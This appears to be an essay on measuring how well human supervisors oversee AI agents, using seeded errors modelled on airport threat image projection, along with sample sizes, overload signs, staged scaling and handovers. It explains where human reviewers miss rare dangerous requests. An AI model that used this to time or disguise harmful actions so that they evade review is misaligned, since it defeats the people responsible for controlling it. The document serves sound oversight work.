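A company that gives each employee ten agents can easily measure how much work gets done. Counting the mistakes that employees miss is much harder, because most stay hidden until they cause damage. A year without incidents could mean that employees catch everything, or that the agents haven't yet tried anything dangerous.

A company can test its supervision ratio with seeded errors, which are harmless mistakes it plants in known places to see whether supervisors catch them. For example, it could replace one of an agent's approval requests with a request to delete a storage volume, and make sure that nothing happens if the supervisor approves it. Anthropic did this once with each of its paid testers. A company could do it continually during its supervisors' ordinary work.

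### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of roughly 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. (The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.)

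*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get baggage containing prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who caught more fake images also caught more of the smuggled items, so seeded errors can identify people who need help. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fake images. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of seeded errors therefore probably catches less than 90 percent of real ones.

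Some of the fakes are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate 600 images, and 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The same researchers later measured the effect of one flaw, a threat that lies at an odd angle to everything around it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) estimates that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent, but the estimate doesn't cover the unlikely scenes.

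Seeded errors for agents could have similar flaws. If every fake request names a project that doesn't exist, supervisors will learn to spot the project name. Copying real near misses and changing the details would work better. The company should also keep replacing the seeded errors that are easiest to spot. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

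Local managers may also make the tests too easy. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate, describes covert tests run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American passengers. When a contractor hired by the TSA tested screeners at 40 airports, they did worse than in earlier tests by local staff. The agency already suspected that some of the local tests had not stayed secret. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results from the fake images, and some airports had switched the images off for long periods because of software problems.

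A team that wants to keep its ten agents per person should not run its own tests, and the company should record missing results as missing, not as passes. Testing alone doesn't fix anything. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), government inspectors still found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017.

### When the test changes the result

People miss rare errors more often than common ones, so planting test errors frequently can raise the detection rate they are meant to measure. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers during screening than six of them did when they read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed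 cancer.

A company that plants 50 errors in one afternoon would be measuring the second situation. Its supervisors would do well that afternoon but probably worse the following week.

Planting errors all year round could keep supervisors more alert, but it can also lead to more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search artificial scans, 4 percent of which contained a simulated tumour. Either two people checked every scan, or one person did, with extra scans containing known tumours added to raise the share to 44 percent. In the more realistic of two experiments, the extra scans led people to find more tumours but also to raise more false alarms. They had become more suspicious, but there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

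More suspicious supervisors may still be worthwhile if a false alarm only makes an agent wait ten minutes. But the company also has to count false alarms by planting harmless requests that look alarming, such as a request to delete a storage volume that really is obsolete.

Short bursts of tests are a weaker remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven measures to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped. The bursts also increased false alarms, and Chen and Howe report that the effect wears off within a few dozen scans.

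The kind of planted error matters as well. In another experiment that Chen and Howe describe, showing people water bottles frequently did not help them find rare guns, so planting typos in code is unlikely to keep anyone alert to a dangerous deletion. An organisation also needs separate results for the rarest dangers, because people may miss most of them and still score well overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of searches in a phone game about airport security, found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items.

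A moderate rate of fakes, such as the 2.9 percent of bags at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, is a reasonable starting point. Even at that rate, if one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor would see about 30 fake dangerous requests for every real one, and might start to assume that anything alarming is a test. Supervisors should have to respond to every alarming request as if it were real, and learn only afterwards whether it was.

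### How many tests are enough?

If a supervisor catches 27 of 30 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 73 to 98 percent. The supervisor might miss anywhere from about one error in 50 to one in four.

A perfect score is less impressive than it looks. If someone misses a share *m* of mistakes, their chance of catching all of *n* seeded errors is:

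chance of a perfect score = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Someone who misses 10 percent of mistakes has a 4 percent chance of catching all 30, and someone who misses 5 percent has a 21 percent chance. So catching 30 out of 30 is good evidence against a miss rate much above 10 percent, but weak evidence against lower ones. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

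The table shows how many tests a company needs to be 95 percent confident of a given detection rate, depending on how many errors the supervisor misses.

| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches more than 90% | 29 tests | 46 | 61 |
| Catches more than 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Catches more than 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A company that relies on supervisors to protect its live database would want something close to the bottom row. These numbers are also valid only if each test is a separate challenge, so 60 copies of the same bug count as closer to one test than to 60.

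Comparing two ratios takes even more tests. If supervisors catch 90 percent of errors with four agents and 80 percent with eight, the company needs about 200 tests at each ratio to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With only 30 tests at each, supervisors would probably catch about 27 errors with four agents and 24 with eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Testing takes longer when the supervisor reviews fewer requests, so good escalation rules make supervision harder to test. At 60 requests an hour, with 3 percent of them fake, 59 tests take about 33 hours. At the same rate of fakes, a supervisor who sees only ten carefully chosen decisions a day would need almost 200 working days.

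Combining the results of 20 supervisors solves much of this problem if the company wants to know whether a ratio works on average, but it doesn't show which supervisors are struggling. At the airport, it took about 100 tests per person to sort screeners roughly into stronger and weaker groups, as long as the average score stayed below 90 percent. For decisions that affect the individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 tests on average. Ten seeded errors are therefore too few to justify disciplining someone who misses two, since the misses are mostly bad luck.

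### Signs of overload

While it collects test results, an organisation can watch for what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "oversight saturation", in which supervisors with too much to review trust agents too readily, approve requests by reflex and eventually disengage. This can happen unnoticed long before anything goes wrong.

The Gradient Institute, which wrote the August 2026 paper for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking several signs of strain. Each of the most obvious signs can also have a harmless cause:

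| Sign | What may be wrong | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every request gets approval | The supervisor has stopped reading | The agents mostly ask to do safe things |
| Reviews take a few seconds | The supervisor is only glancing at requests | The requests are simple, or the supervisor knows the project well |
| Requests wait a long time | The supervisor has too many agents | One difficult case is holding up several minor ones |
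| The supervisor stops overriding agents | The supervisor has given up | The agents have improved, or an AI reviewer now blocks the bad actions first |

Healthy-looking numbers can also mislead. A supervisor who approves everything would probably have a short queue, for example. If requests double from 30 to 60 an hour and the queue doesn't grow, the supervisor may be coping well or may have halved the time spent on each request.

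These signs are easy to collect and help in deciding where to look, but only a count of missed mistakes can show whether supervision has failed. The paper suggests reusing old decisions as well as seeding errors. Experts judge a sample of these decisions with plenty of time, and the company compares their verdicts with what supervisors caught under normal pressure. If the experts find 40 bad actions and supervisors had stopped 22 of them, the detection rate was 55 percent. This method uses real mistakes, so supervisors can't recognise them as fakes. However, it probably overstates the detection rate, because the experts will miss some mistakes too.

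When the load exceeds the maximum, the paper recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. It doesn't suggest what the maximum should be, so each company has to find its own.

### Adding agents in stages

One way to find it is to start low and increase the number of agents only while the results hold:

1. Start with one or two agents in a sandbox, with few permissions, and give the supervisor plenty of time.
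2. Plant seeded errors, and record the detection rate, the false alarms and how long the supervisor takes to stop the agent.
3. Decide in advance what results would justify another agent.
4. Add one agent and change nothing else, because a new model or a new kind of work would make the results hard to compare.
5. Test again, and add another agent only if detection and response time have held.
6. Cut back as soon as a named trigger occurs, and look for the cause afterwards.

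The capacity formula from robotics can give a rough estimate of the limit, but the organisation should rely on its test results if they differ. Response time matters as much as detection, since a supervisor who notices every bad deletion two minutes late would have a 100 percent detection rate and still lose the database.

Triggers for cutting back could include a real incident, a missed error that could destroy data, an urgent request that waits more than 15 minutes, or a switch to a different model. A falling detection rate should be another. Suppose the company cuts back whenever a supervisor misses at least three of ten seeded errors. A supervisor whose detection rate has dropped to 60 percent would set off this trigger 83 percent of the time, and one who catches 90 percent would set it off 7 percent of the time. Over ten rounds, the second supervisor has about an even chance of at least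 one false trigger.

It makes sense to demand strong evidence before adding agents and to accept weak evidence for removing them, because removing an agent for a few weeks loses some output, while adding one too many could cause the company to lose its data.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports a similar approach. Its companion report on agents recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability. This is a sensible rule for permissions, but an agent's reliability isn't enough to justify a higher supervision ratio. People check reliable machines less carefully, so an organisation has to measure the supervisor's performance as well as the agent's.

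Zhu and Cai (2026) come closer to this in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* with "justified delegation", which means letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures, recover safely and stay in control. They present this as a guideline rather than a proven method, and no company appears to have published results from increasing its supervision ratio in this way.

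### Nights, handovers and absence

A ratio that works during the day may fail at night, so the company should test both shifts and report the results separately. If supervisors catch 45 of 50 seeded errors by day and 5 of 10 at night, the combined rate of 83 percent looks tolerable even though the night shift misses half of its errors.

Performance can also drop within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rates fell after ten minutes when they were busy. Airports commonly move screeners to another position after about 20 minutes. Rotating people who supervise agents is harder because the new supervisor takes over several half-finished jobs, while a new screener can start with the next bag.

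A handover test can measure how much a new supervisor knows about the agents they are taking over. The Gradient Institute suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened, and where somebody could have intervened. At a handover, the new supervisor could do the same for each running agent, and the organisation could plant an error in the next half hour to see whether they notice it. If supervisors often fail, the organisation should pause the agents during handovers or run fewer of them.

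A supervisor's absence changes the ratio without anyone deciding to change it. If two supervisors have six agents each and one is ill, the other has 12, a number the company may never have tested. The company could pause the absent supervisor's agents, or give each supervisor few enough agents that a colleague can safely take them over.

Agents that run when nobody is on duty also need a limit on how long they can run unattended. METR's time horizons can't be used to set this limit because, as Zhu and Cai point out, they don't show how long an agent can safely go unattended. The Gradient Institute recommends a time limit that automatically shuts down agents still running after the agent in charge of them has stopped. A similar limit could stop any agent whose human supervisor fails to check in.

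Supervisors returning from a long absence may need time to readjust. According to Grover, the TSA requires screeners to retrain after an absence, and the amount of retraining depends on how long they were away. A supervisor back from a month's leave could start with two agents and return to six after passing a few tests.

### Keeping the skills to supervise

The Gradient Institute lists supervisors' loss of skill as a late stage of oversight saturation and recommends reserving a share of the decisions or actions for people. It gives no data on how quickly skills fade or how large that share should be. A company could start by having developers fix one bug in ten themselves, then check whether they catch more seeded errors than colleagues who only supervise.

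Test scores could hide the decline. A supervisor who sees the same kinds of seeded error every month may get better at spotting them while forgetting how the rest of the system works. Seeding new and harder errors would help, as would asking the supervisor to explain what is wrong instead of just clicking "reject".

Some tests should also cover repairing damage. Someone may catch every dangerous deletion in the approval queue and still not know how to restore the database without an agent's help. Practising a restoration on a copy twice a year would expose this gap before an emergency.
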